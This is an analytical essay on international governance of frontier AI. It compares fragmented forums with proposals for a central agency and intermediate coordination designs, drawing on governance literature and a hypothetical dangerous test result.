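Critics of fragmentation can point to work that governments started and then neglected. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts of June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima Process, whose new reporting framework had launched only weeks earlier. Some participants in the July discussion they summarize also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage governments to treat AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

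So many meetings plausibly scattered officials' attention, but the evidence is thin. A crowded calendar doesn't show that anyone neglected frontier risk because of it. Stronger evidence would be a safety institute losing staff to other forums, or a government using its work in one forum as an excuse for inaction in another.

The loss of continuity between summits is better documented. Governments discussed severe-risk thresholds in Seoul but had nobody to remind them of the task in Paris, because the summits had no permanent staff and the new host had other priorities.

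However, this results more from the summits' informality than from the number of forums. A new host could have changed the subject even if the summits had been the only international forum on AI, and an organization with a fixed mandate and its own staff could have kept working on thresholds however many other AI bodies existed. Fragmentation may have contributed indirectly, since governments that can easily start another informal meeting have less reason to pay for a permanent organization.

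The most serious complaint is that no international agreement places a binding limit on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention has a different subject, and the EU's AI Act covers only one region. Three years after the Bletchley summit, a developer outside the EU can still release a dangerous system without breaking any international rule written for AI.

### Other explanations for the same record

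Opposition from a great power explains the lack of binding limits at least as well as fragmentation does. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States has opposed binding limits in nearly every forum, so it would probably have opposed them in a single merged forum too. Forums that decide by consensus can also stall when few others cover the same subject, as the talks on autonomous weapons did for years.

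Participants in the July discussion took a similar view. They expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. They also agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

Changes of government explain some of the reversals. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted binding export controls on the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain advanced models. According to Chesterman, the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. No international forum was involved, and the rule was adopted and abandoned for entirely domestic reasons. The change of administration also explains much of the shift in tone between Bletchley and Vance's speech in Paris.

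The US election of November 2024 doesn't explain the Paris agenda, because France had already settled on an "action" summit with broad themes. This is some of the best evidence that the change of host itself affected the agenda.

Commercial interest may explain the record on company commitments. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. In any forum, this attitude would produce a voluntary framework in which each company sets its own thresholds. But at the Security Council in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing,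 so this request may also serve their interests.

Visible danger may matter more than any of these factors. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions usually requires a crisis, as when governments founded the League of Nations and the UN after world wars. AI has had no comparable disaster, but concern about new models' hacking skills grew in the spring of 2026, and the Hugging Face breach followed in the summer. During those months, an administration hostile to international AI rules arranged early access to models at home and proposed an incident channel to China. The number of forums had hardly changed, so it can't explain the administration's shift.

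### Is strategic AI outside the regime complex?

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argues that the debate about fragmentation overlooks the most dangerous systems. Max divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many fields, into commercial systems, which companies build for the public, and strategic systems, which states develop for defence and intelligence.

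The argument has three steps:

1. The idea of a regime complex presumes that all its institutions deal with a single issue.
2. Commercial AI fits this idea, because regulators, engineers and campaign groups deal with one another on concrete problems and share some basic aims.
3. Strategic AI does not, because rival states pursue incompatible goals in secret and lack shared norms, openness about their capabilities and ways to verify promises.

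Max concludes that strategic AI "escapes regime complexity altogether". If so, better coordination among forums would do little to govern it, because they cover only commercial AI. Max expects cooperation on standards to continue alongside an arms race for a long time.

This is a useful warning because none of the company commitments made at the summits would bind a secret military programme, and the UN scientific panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. If the worst dangers come from such programmes, real progress on the first three outcomes in the opening table could still leave the main problem unaddressed.

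The division between the two kinds of system is much less clear in practice. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was a commercial product until the US government, citing security, stopped foreigners from using it. Max anticipates such cases and describes a struggle over where the boundary lies. But if frontier systems keep crossing that boundary, it is hard to assign them either to a sphere that forums govern or to one that forums can't reach.

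A lack of trust also seems less of an obstacle than Max assumes. On the Brookings podcast, the technology scholar David Edelman says that US–China talks depend on mutual interest, not trust, and recalls that Washington and Moscow managed to discuss security during the Cold War. The US and China both fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks. The understandings they reached in 2026 are limited and unverified, but they concern strategic AI and are between the two states least likely to cooperate under Max's theory.

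Max relies heavily on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, in which energy trade continued despite a security crisis. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU sharply cut its imports of Russian gas. Cooperation on commercial AI may be equally vulnerable if US-China relations become much worse.

### Which comparisons are informative

The lack of a treaty is weak evidence about fragmentation, because it was likely either way. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that fragmentation seriously hindered binding limits and that it did not. Suppose also that the chance of having no treaty by late 2026 was 0.95 if it did and 0.90 if it did not, given American opposition. The probability that fragmentation was a serious obstacle then becomes

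0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The observation has moved the probability by about one percentage point. The cluster of company policies around the Paris summit is stronger evidence. If the chance of such a cluster was 0.8 with an effective deadline and 0.2 without one, the same calculation raises the probability that the deadline mattered from 0.5 to 0.8. All these inputs are invented, but the contrast between the two cases would hold under fairly large changes to them.

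Comparing Bletchley with Paris is also informative because the summit series stayed the same while the host changed, and the French agenda predates the American election. Comparing the Safety Report with the UN panel gives reasonable evidence on speed. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change are less helpful because too much else differs. For example, Edelman notes that no state has a monopoly on AI.

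Whether fragmentation helped or hindered depends on what would have happened if governments had assigned frontier risk to a single body in 2023. That body might have continued the work on thresholds, or the United States might have left it in 2025 and taken the most important developers with it. Four summits and one network are too few cases to determine statistically which outcome was more likely.

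The evidence suggests that fragmentation has both helped and hindered the governance of frontier risk, though fairly modestly. The freedom to start small forums probably sped up scientific assessment, government testing and company policies, perhaps by a year or two. Work on severe-risk thresholds probably lost continuity, more because the forums were informal than because there were many of them. There is little evidence that fragmentation prevented binding limits that the United States would otherwise have accepted, or that it much affected crisis contact with China. Confidence is moderate in the judgement about speed and lower in the one about binding limits, because no permanent body has existed to show whether one would have changed what governments were willing to accept.

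## Would one central body govern frontier AI better than many?

No permanent international body has ever had authority over frontier AI, so both supporters and critics of creating one have to rely on evidence from other fields. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. In this sense, trade is highly centralized under the WTO, while environmental policy is much less centralized.

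### The case for one body

A few companies, mostly in two countries, build frontier AI, and they train it on chips from a concentrated supply chain. Supporters of a central body think this makes control possible. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and give three reasons why researchers prefer international rules to national ones:

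- The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation.
- Harm from AI can cross borders.
- Governments that compete with one another may neglect safety.

These reasons support international rules, but not yet an international organization, since governments could sign a treaty and each enforce it at home. But the United States is unlikely to take China's word that a data centre complies, and neither country would welcome the other's inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could reduce this suspicion. A single agency could also keep one record of who owns which chips, and governments would know whom to alert in an emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting on high-risk models, citing the convention that requires urgent notice of nuclear accidents.

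The idea has some political support. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to use Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres has called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight. Common standards would still be much less than an agency with inspectors.

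### What the proposed agencies could do

*International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), lists 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Proposals that include enforcement most often copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Others resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards that national regulators apply. The table compares plans by three leaders of OpenAI, by Chesterman, by Robert Trager and colleagues, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and by Tolga Bilge.

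| Proposal | Main powers of the new body |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders (2023) | Inspect AI systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment |
| Chesterman (2021) | Write safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, share information, warn of emergencies |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Certify that a country oversees AI properly; certified countries restrict AI trade with the rest |
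| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Monitor and enforce a limit on the computation used in training |
| Bilge | Run a joint laboratory, the only place allowed to train models above one limit; nobody may exceed a higher one |

The plan by Trager and colleagues most closely resembles civil aviation regulation. An international agency would assess countries, and each country would regulate its own companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Other countries would restrict trade with any country that failed the assessment. These restrictions work only if large markets apply them, and many governments would find it painful to block American AI.

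According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the IAEA's safeguards have no force independent of the UN Security Council, where permanent members can protect their allies. An AI agency that relied on the Council in the same way could enforce nothing against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both hold vetoes.

Some plans combine several institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Haydn Belfield's plan for an IAEA-style agency, domestic regulation, a chip agreement similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to an initial UN-convened agency by 2028.

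### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers could continue only while public testers found the risk acceptable. It would cover civilian and military systems, public and private, and they consider it effective only if both the United States and China join. It would work as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set a threshold for training computation, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The treaty regulates development above it.
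2. Institutes or other public bodies test models above the threshold during development, with access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
4. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use.
5. Authorities track chip sales, look for data centres by satellite and energy use, and inspect sites. An international institution might do the inspections.
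6. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government concerned must make sure that development pauses.

Scholefield and colleagues propose common rules, but they leave technical judgements to national institutes and rely on states to stop developers, so their plan is only partly centralized. They also reject the exemption that some other plans give to an international laboratory.

Setting a limit on training computation is difficult. Other proposals for international agreements have suggested limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given model halved every year, then after three years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that once took 8 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review the limit at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of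 months.

The tests are a more serious weakness. The British institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe, so somebody has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries, but accept that nobody can yet supply the ideal kind. The researcher Luca Righetti expects that governments will have to show convincing evidence of danger before they can stop anyone. Good answers to biology questions, for example, don't necessarily show that a model can help an amateur make a weapon. The same treaty could therefore stop most frontier development or almost none, depending on whether developers have to prove safety or governments have to prove danger.

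### Can an agency check AI as it checks uranium?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Many express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work. Nuclear material is physical and measurable, while software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. There is also no consensus on AI's dangers like the one on nuclear dangers that followed Hiroshima.

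The best reply is that inspectors could check the hardware. Mauricio Baker, in a work that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying compliance could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early. However, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and counting them does nothing about models that have already been released. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the more ambitious tools, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are not yet good enough for governance. An agency founded now could probably monitor large data centres, but it would have trouble showing what was happening inside them.

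### Political power and the cost of taking part

Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations, including political power, which favours centralization. Their main example is the WTO, whose rules were so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without such an authority, contradictions can last for decades. The Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree to correct this.

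The WTO example is slightly awkward because it shows a strong institution discouraging useful rules in another field. Cihon and colleagues raise a deeper objection themselves. The WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had American support, so their strength may have come from American power. The later paralysis of the WTO's appeals court fits this objection well. AI has become far more capable since 2020, which strengthens the case for a powerful body, but American opposition to global AI rules has made such a body less likely to get the support it would need.

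Efficiency and participation are also reasons to centralize. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion, in which governments pay for travel, reports and secretariats many times over. Poorer countries and campaign groups drop out first. AI bodies also compete for the same few technical experts.

The spread of AI meetings since 2020 has made this argument stronger. But a single body gives companies a single place to lobby, and Cihon and colleagues worry that the body would favour companies if campaign groups weren't there to push back. Governments can also save money without a world agency, as the merger of GPAI into the OECD's AI work showed.

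### Slowness and brittleness

The history of international negotiations suggests that a central body could be slow to set up and slow to act. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

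The tariff comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the Uruguay Round also created the WTO and the TRIPS agreement on patents. Still, AI has two features that Cihon and colleagues associate with slow negotiations: states have very unequal stakes, and companies know much more than governments. Progress since 2020 has made delay a bigger problem. At the slower of the rates that the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. Over the 91 months that the Uruguay Round took, it would double 13 times, an increase of about 8,000 times. Nobody can safely extend the trend that far, but a treaty that took that long would regulate AI systems that didn't exist when negotiations began.

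A central body can also fail to adapt or fall under the control of those it regulates. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of being unduly influenced by corporations during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. If many separate bodies governed AI instead, they would all have to fail at once to do the same damage.

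How brittle a central body is depends heavily on its design, though. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and modules that members can add later. Powerful companies can also capture a fragmented system, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. Informal forums have since proved brittle too, as governments at the AI summits dropped their work on severe-risk thresholds after one change of host. The slowness argument is therefore considerably stronger than it was in 2020, while the brittleness argument is about as strong as before.

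### Strict rules or many members?

An agreement can usually have demanding rules (depth) or many members (breadth), but not both. Cihon and colleagues use the Paris climate agreement as their example. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they wrote an agreement with few legal obligations that a president could join without Senate approval. All parties accepted weaker rules to include the United States, which later announced that it would leave.

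Cihon and colleagues count the trade-off between strong rules and wide membership against centralization, because the main attraction of a central body is that it would have both. They see more promise in separate agreements on, for instance, testing standards, liability and limits on the use of autonomous weapons, because a great power could accept one or two of them. The obvious objection is that small treaties involve the same trade-off, since a separate treaty on testing would also be either strict or widely acceptable.

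For frontier risk, a missing great power matters more than it does for many other problems. Suppose two blocs build frontier AI, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period. If a and b are the two chances and they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

| Rules | Bloc A | Bloc B | At least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 19.0% |
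| Strict, A only | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Strict, A only, and B speeds up to take the lead | 2% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Moderate, both | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Token, both | 9% | 9% | 17.2% |

In this invented example, neither extreme is attractive. Strict rules for one bloc cut that bloc's risk by 80%. Shared rules reduce the overall risk more if they cut each bloc's risk by more than about 39%, so they can be roughly half as effective per bloc and still do better. A declaration that changes almost nothing is worse than strict rules for one bloc, even if everybody signs it. Strict rules that bind neither bloc would leave the overall risk at 19%.

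The United States was reluctant to support international AI governance even before the current administration turned against global rules. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, before talks moved to the OECD. By 2026 the American rejection had become much broader, which makes the choice between depth of rules and breadth of membership harder. The limited understandings between the United States and China in 2026 are a small sign that both might accept some shared rules, though not necessarily through a central body.

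### Forum shopping and coordination

The last two considerations could favour either side. One is forum shopping. Rich countries steered intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development conference, and later moved it from WIPO to the WTO. A single body might have prevented this. But supporters of the landmine ban succeeded only because they could leave a blocked forum, and they could not have done so if one central body had been the only forum.

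A great power could still bypass a central body by making bilateral deals. Whether a central body would prevent forum shopping seems less important than it did in 2020, because there have been few clear cases of it over AI and the United States has opposed international limits nearly everywhere.

A central body can improve coordination by stopping its departments from issuing contradictory rules. Separate institutions may also learn to cooperate, and some scholars expect them to be more creative because they can try different policies. The history of trade supports both views, since the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and many smaller deals eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades.

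Cihon and colleagues proposed answering this question by monitoring whether AI bodies contradict each other, whether they take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. They suggested surveying experts, mapping who cites whom, and using software to compare texts for contradictions. The evidence since then suggests that open contradictions are fairly rare and that there is some cooperation. For example, the International AI Safety Report leaves some subjects to the UN panel. The bodies have done poorly at filling gaps. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that outperform people at every task as problems without clear coverage in international law, and no AI treaty has set limits on either.

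### A fate worse than fragmentation

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse. An agency that failed publicly might discredit later and better proposals. One that survived without achieving anything might block them, because governments could say that an existing body already covered the subject. Such an agency would also draw staff and attention away from bodies with more experience. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, reached the same conclusion about AI that could generally match or exceed human abilities.

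The choice resembles a bet. Let q be the chance that the new body is well designed, G its benefit over fragmentation if it is, and B the harm if it isn't. Founding it is worthwhile if

q × G > (1 − q) × B

If G and B are equal, q must exceed one half. If a bad body would do twice as much harm as a good one would do good, q must exceed two thirds. Cihon and colleagues did not estimate these values, but in 2020 they clearly thought creating a central body was too risky and advised first watching how the existing bodies developed.

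That advice assumes that waiting does fairly little harm, because governments can centralize later, whereas a bad institution may be hard to remove. But a frontier AI disaster could also be irreversible, and rapid progress since 2020 has made the risk of waiting harder to dismiss. A weak agency may also do less harm than feared. WAICO was founded when many AI bodies already existed, so a disappointing institution doesn't always keep others out.

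### Who would build it?

Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later wrote a 600-page book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). It offers ways to judge whether a set of AI institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but doesn't recommend a single design. In a review essay, Chesterman objects that institutional design can't be separated from the question of who holds power. He observes that the book uses the word "we" more than 400 times, and argues that explaining why "we" need global governance doesn't explain why those able to create it would do so.

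Chesterman describes that power as divided between governments and companies. Governments can regulate markets, restrict chips and impose costs on companies. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it, and they also control much of the computing power and expertise that a regulator would need. Chesterman has proposed a central agency himself, but he recalls that when UN members discussed institutions for AI in 2024, they had no appetite for anything ambitious "and even less money".

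The objection applies as much to many small forums as to one large one, since neither can compel a company to act without a government's help. It may also understate governments' power over companies. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models almost overnight. AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which makes it easier for the American and Chinese governments to control and harder for anyone else. A central agency would therefore depend on those two governments for its authority, regardless of the powers in its charter.

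The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules, and the American government rejected the idea, so the companies are not always the obstacle. But asking for rules in general is easier than promising to obey an inspector, and neither company has had to decide whether to accept a foreign order to stop training.

### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a central body would cover. Neither side's case depends on having one organization govern all of AI. Scholefield and colleagues leave jobs, inequality and the environment out of their treaty, and Cihon and colleagues accept that a central body could be limited to high-risk uses or to computing hardware.

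The two sides differ more on what governments might accept. Supporters of the existing regime complex expect years of difficult negotiation and prefer voluntary agreements that could lead to stronger ones. Scholefield and colleagues think the danger is too severe for that approach, but concede that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently. They recommend reporting AI incidents now, partly because people may respond only to evidence of actual harm.

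Nuclear history gives some support to both. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible only in 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Bold proposals were seriously considered in the 1940s, but an agreement was not possible until the leading powers wanted the same limit.

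One central body would probably govern frontier AI better than many if the United States and China both joined, inspectors could verify large training runs, and the rules could change every few months. None of these conditions held in late 2026. Without the two leading powers, a central body could still set standards and collect reports, but existing bodies already do both, and a new one would need a good reason to take over their staff and money.

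## What could be built between one body and many?

Several research teams have looked for ways to improve on the existing AI bodies without waiting for the United States and China to accept a central one. They disagree about how much governments should plan. The most planned approach would have governments assign each task to a suitable institution, while the least planned would let forums multiply and rely on the links between them.

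### Dividing the work by function

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick identify four functions and ask which institutions in other fields could serve as models for each.

| Function | Possible models | Difficulty in copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Its assessments appear only every six or seven years |
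| Common standards | Civil aviation agency (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force | AI affects every industry; rival blocs could set rival standards |
| Access to AI | Global health funds; sharing of nuclear technology in return for safeguards | Countries that dislike Western conditions could turn to China |
| Collective security | Nuclear inspections, export controls, hotlines, disease monitoring | Private companies lead, and software spreads more easily than uranium |

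Klein and Patrick think separate institutions suit AI because membership can vary with the task. Almost any country could benefit from a fund that pays for access to AI, but only a few could control exports of advanced chips. They would also rather start with voluntary agreements than wait for a treaty.

The Financial Action Task Force shows how a small group can influence outsiders. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it remains an informal arrangement. It lists countries with weak controls, and banks then tend to reduce their business there. A similar body could rate how well countries supervise AI developers, which might discourage companies from moving to the most lenient countries. But Klein and Patrick warn that BRICS or another coalition could copy the method.

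In March 2024, they expected governments to agree soonest on a scientific body and to find security hardest. That forecast has held up fairly well, since the UN now has a scientific panel but no international agreement limits frontier AI. They also expected crisis preparedness to be easier than other security work, and the incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 supports that view slightly.

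The main objection is that the functions conflict, and dividing them among institutions doesn't resolve that. Suppose a fund wants to give forty poorer countries a powerful model, and a security group wants to withhold it because criminals could misuse it. Neither could overrule the other. Klein and Patrick recognize this tension and recommend that governments negotiate shared principles early. But the fund and the security group could both accept the principle of "safe and equitable access" and still disagree about the model.

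### Connecting the bodies that exist

Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the existing regime complex before adding institutions. They think rivalry between states and the poor functioning of international institutions make ambitious new agencies unlikely, and that more institutions could scatter authority further. They propose common targets, better information sharing, partnerships between institutions and procedures for resolving conflicts. Work could then continue in one forum while another was deadlocked.

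An expert body would develop the common goals. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues suggested that the OECD fill this role for now by producing indicators of good governance, country rankings and advice on particular risks. Because many governments might see the OECD as unrepresentative, the G20 would delegate specific projects to it, as it has done with parts of international tax policy. The UN's scientific panel has since taken over some of the expert role, but it doesn't recommend policies, so governments could still use the OECD for policy advice.

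Better coordination does little to reduce rivalry, which is the more serious obstacle to addressing frontier risk. Roberts and colleagues accept that governments and companies could shirk their responsibilities or break promises, as some have done with climate pledges. They are reassured by research that found the boldest climate pledges to be the most credible. That finding may not apply to AI, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions more easily than they can tell whether a developer has tested a model properly.

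The "anchors and hooks" model is a tool for this kind of coordination. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published jointly with Microsoft, defines an anchor as an instrument that other governance efforts build on, and a hook as one that extends an anchor to another subject or a different level of detail. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risks. It also works as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

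The practical benefit is less repeated work. In the April 2026 discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, participants suggested mapping national frameworks to the G7 code, an American risk management framework and an international management standard. A company that complied with one could then see how much of the others it had already covered. Some participants thought that reconciling overlapping requirements burdened small organizations and public bodies most. Supporters of the model argue that rules can be coherent without being identical if they are well connected.

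However, mapping the rules doesn't determine which rule should prevail. Partnership on AI accepts that different users may choose different anchors. Participants in the April discussion warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They also worried that harmonized rules could sink to the lowest common denominator.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are less concerned about duplication. They propose a "network of networks" in which governments, companies and experts work through many linked forums. If one forum fails, the others continue. Governments can also compare several approaches, as Keohane and Victor recommended for climate policy. Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, consider the overlap among standards bodies a weakness because it lets companies choose the body they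 prefer.

The internet is the model for this network. No central body governs it, and loosely connected organizations maintain its technical standards. Kerry and colleagues see this as evidence that such governance can last, but also as a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. They also doubt that a network can bypass the largest powers on every subject. On military AI, they think no broader agreement is possible until the United States and China agree.

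The internet analogy is weakest for restrictions. Extra routes make the internet more reliable because a message can take any of them, but they can make a restriction less reliable because a developer looking for permission needs only one lenient government. More forums also need more coordination. With n bodies, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might have to agree on who does what. The twelve bodies listed earlier form 66 pairs, and twenty would form 190.

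### Adjusting the system as AI changes

Maas is less concerned with choosing a structure than with keeping it up to date. As Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, explains, Maas proposes five steps:

1. Examine where a proposed regime comes from and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist.
3. Track whether they are becoming more fragmented or more integrated.
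4. Assess how this affects their effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Design ways to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent.

The reason to repeat this exercise is that AI changes what people can do, how international law works and which institutions matter, so a fixed design goes out of date. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas notes that the United States revised its threshold for what counted as a supercomputer six times in under a decade. The threshold rose about 436-fold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. A treaty that had fixed the 1991 number would soon have covered fairly ordinary computers.

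Maas also argues that governance can be effective without a single comprehensive treaty, and that political conditions for governing technology have changed suddenly before. Rayón-Viña objects that Maas's approach requires analysts and coordination that many governments lack, and that Maas doesn't explain in detail who would pay for this work. Rayón-Viña also finds too little about who wins and loses from each reform. A government whose companies benefit from an outdated threshold may understand the problem and still refuse to change the threshold.

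### A dangerous test result

A hypothetical case shows where the designs differ. A company in country A plans to release a new model in ten days. An outside laboratory finds that untrained people using the model complete far more of the steps towards making a dangerous weapon than people using only a search engine. The company disputes the laboratory's method, and country A's government refuses to delay the release. Customers in countries B and C are waiting for access.

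Today, it isn't clear whom the laboratory should tell about a worrying test result. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is a poor fit because nobody has been harmed yet. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving frontier models as serious incidents, but a test result isn't a breach.

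Nobody has applied the three designs below to a case like this, so the answers are inferences from the proposals.

| | Division by function | Strengthened regime complex | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | A crisis body, which alerts governments | A body with an agreed remit, which informs its partners | Whichever institutes the laboratory knows |
| Who checks? | A scientific body with access to the model | Testers using a method agreed in advance | Several national institutes at once |
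| Who can require action? | Country A; B and C in their own markets | The same | The same |
| What if A refuses? | Other members block the model and rate A's oversight as poor | A conflict procedure, then public pressure | Willing governments act without the others |

Under the division by function, B and C could follow the example of civil aviation. Klein and Patrick note that when an airline breaks the rules, all ICAO members are expected to bar it from their airspace. The weak point is the handover between institutions, because the crisis, scientific and standards bodies would have ten days to accept one another's conclusions. A poor rating for country A would probably come too late to stop this release, though it might influence the next one.

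The strengthened regime complex would save time if governments had already agreed what "substantial help" means and which test measures it. The company would then have fewer grounds to dispute the method, and Country A would find it more embarrassing to reject a test it had accepted earlier. But Roberts and colleagues don't specify a conflict procedure that could overrule Country A, and no government is likely to accept one soon.

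The network could react fastest, because country B could act as soon as its own institute was convinced. But country C might reach the opposite conclusion and allow the model, and customers in B could then try to get access through C. If the company published the weights, blocking sales would achieve little anywhere. Only country A could reliably prevent publication, so its refusal is a serious problem under all three designs.

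Having several institutes check the result is useful only if governments know how to combine their answers. Suppose each institute recognizes a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly raises the alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. If three institutes work independently, the results depend heavily on the rule for acting:

| Rule for acting | Dangerous model caught | False alarm on a safe model |
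|---|---|---|
| One institute decides | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Any one of three is enough | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three agree | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three agree | 51.2% | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, and real institutes would make some of the same mistakes as one another because they share methods. But without an agreed rule, country A could insist on unanimity while country B acted on a single alarm, even though both cited the same three tests.

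### Which tasks can be shared?

The case suggests that some tasks can safely be spread across many bodies, while others may need one recognized authority. This division is an inference from an invented example, and none of the proposals divides tasks in exactly this way.

Research, training and the development of test methods seem safe to leave to several organizations at once. If two organizations train the same officials, they waste some money. If two laboratories get different results, the disagreement may reveal a fault in one of the tests. Governments can use both sets of results without immediately deciding which is right.

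A crisis warning is useful only if it reaches someone who knows they have to act. A laboratory that has to choose among a dozen bodies may pick the wrong one, and each body may assume another is dealing with the problem. A single recognized recipient, staffed around the clock and obliged to inform every affected government, would avoid both problems. Many people should still be able to send warnings, as they can in the World Health Organization's outbreak networks.

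Verification may also need one authority once governments have agreed on a limit. If countries A and B each chose their own inspector, each could cite a favourable report. Both would need to promise in advance to accept the finding of one body, or the result of one rule for combining several reports. That body wouldn't need the power to punish anyone. It could also be separate from the one that receives warnings, so its role would be much narrower than that of a single agency for all of AI.

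Even shareable work has limits when it involves weapons, because every repeated test gives more people access to dangerous details. One possible compromise is to follow ICAO, which publishes the results of its safety audits but shares security audit results only among member states. An AI body could similarly announce that a model had failed a test but restrict information about how it failed.

Several findings would count against this division. If separate warning networks regularly delivered AI alerts on time and without confusion, a single recipient would be unnecessary. If the United States and China successfully inspected each other, as Cold War rivals observed each other's military exercises, verification between them might not need a common authority. Conversely, if competing laboratories repeatedly delayed urgent decisions or leaked dangerous results, research would need tighter control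 than this division suggests. Governments could test whether alerts need a single recipient fairly cheaply by sending a simulated warning through the existing bodies and recording who received it, how long it took and what they did.
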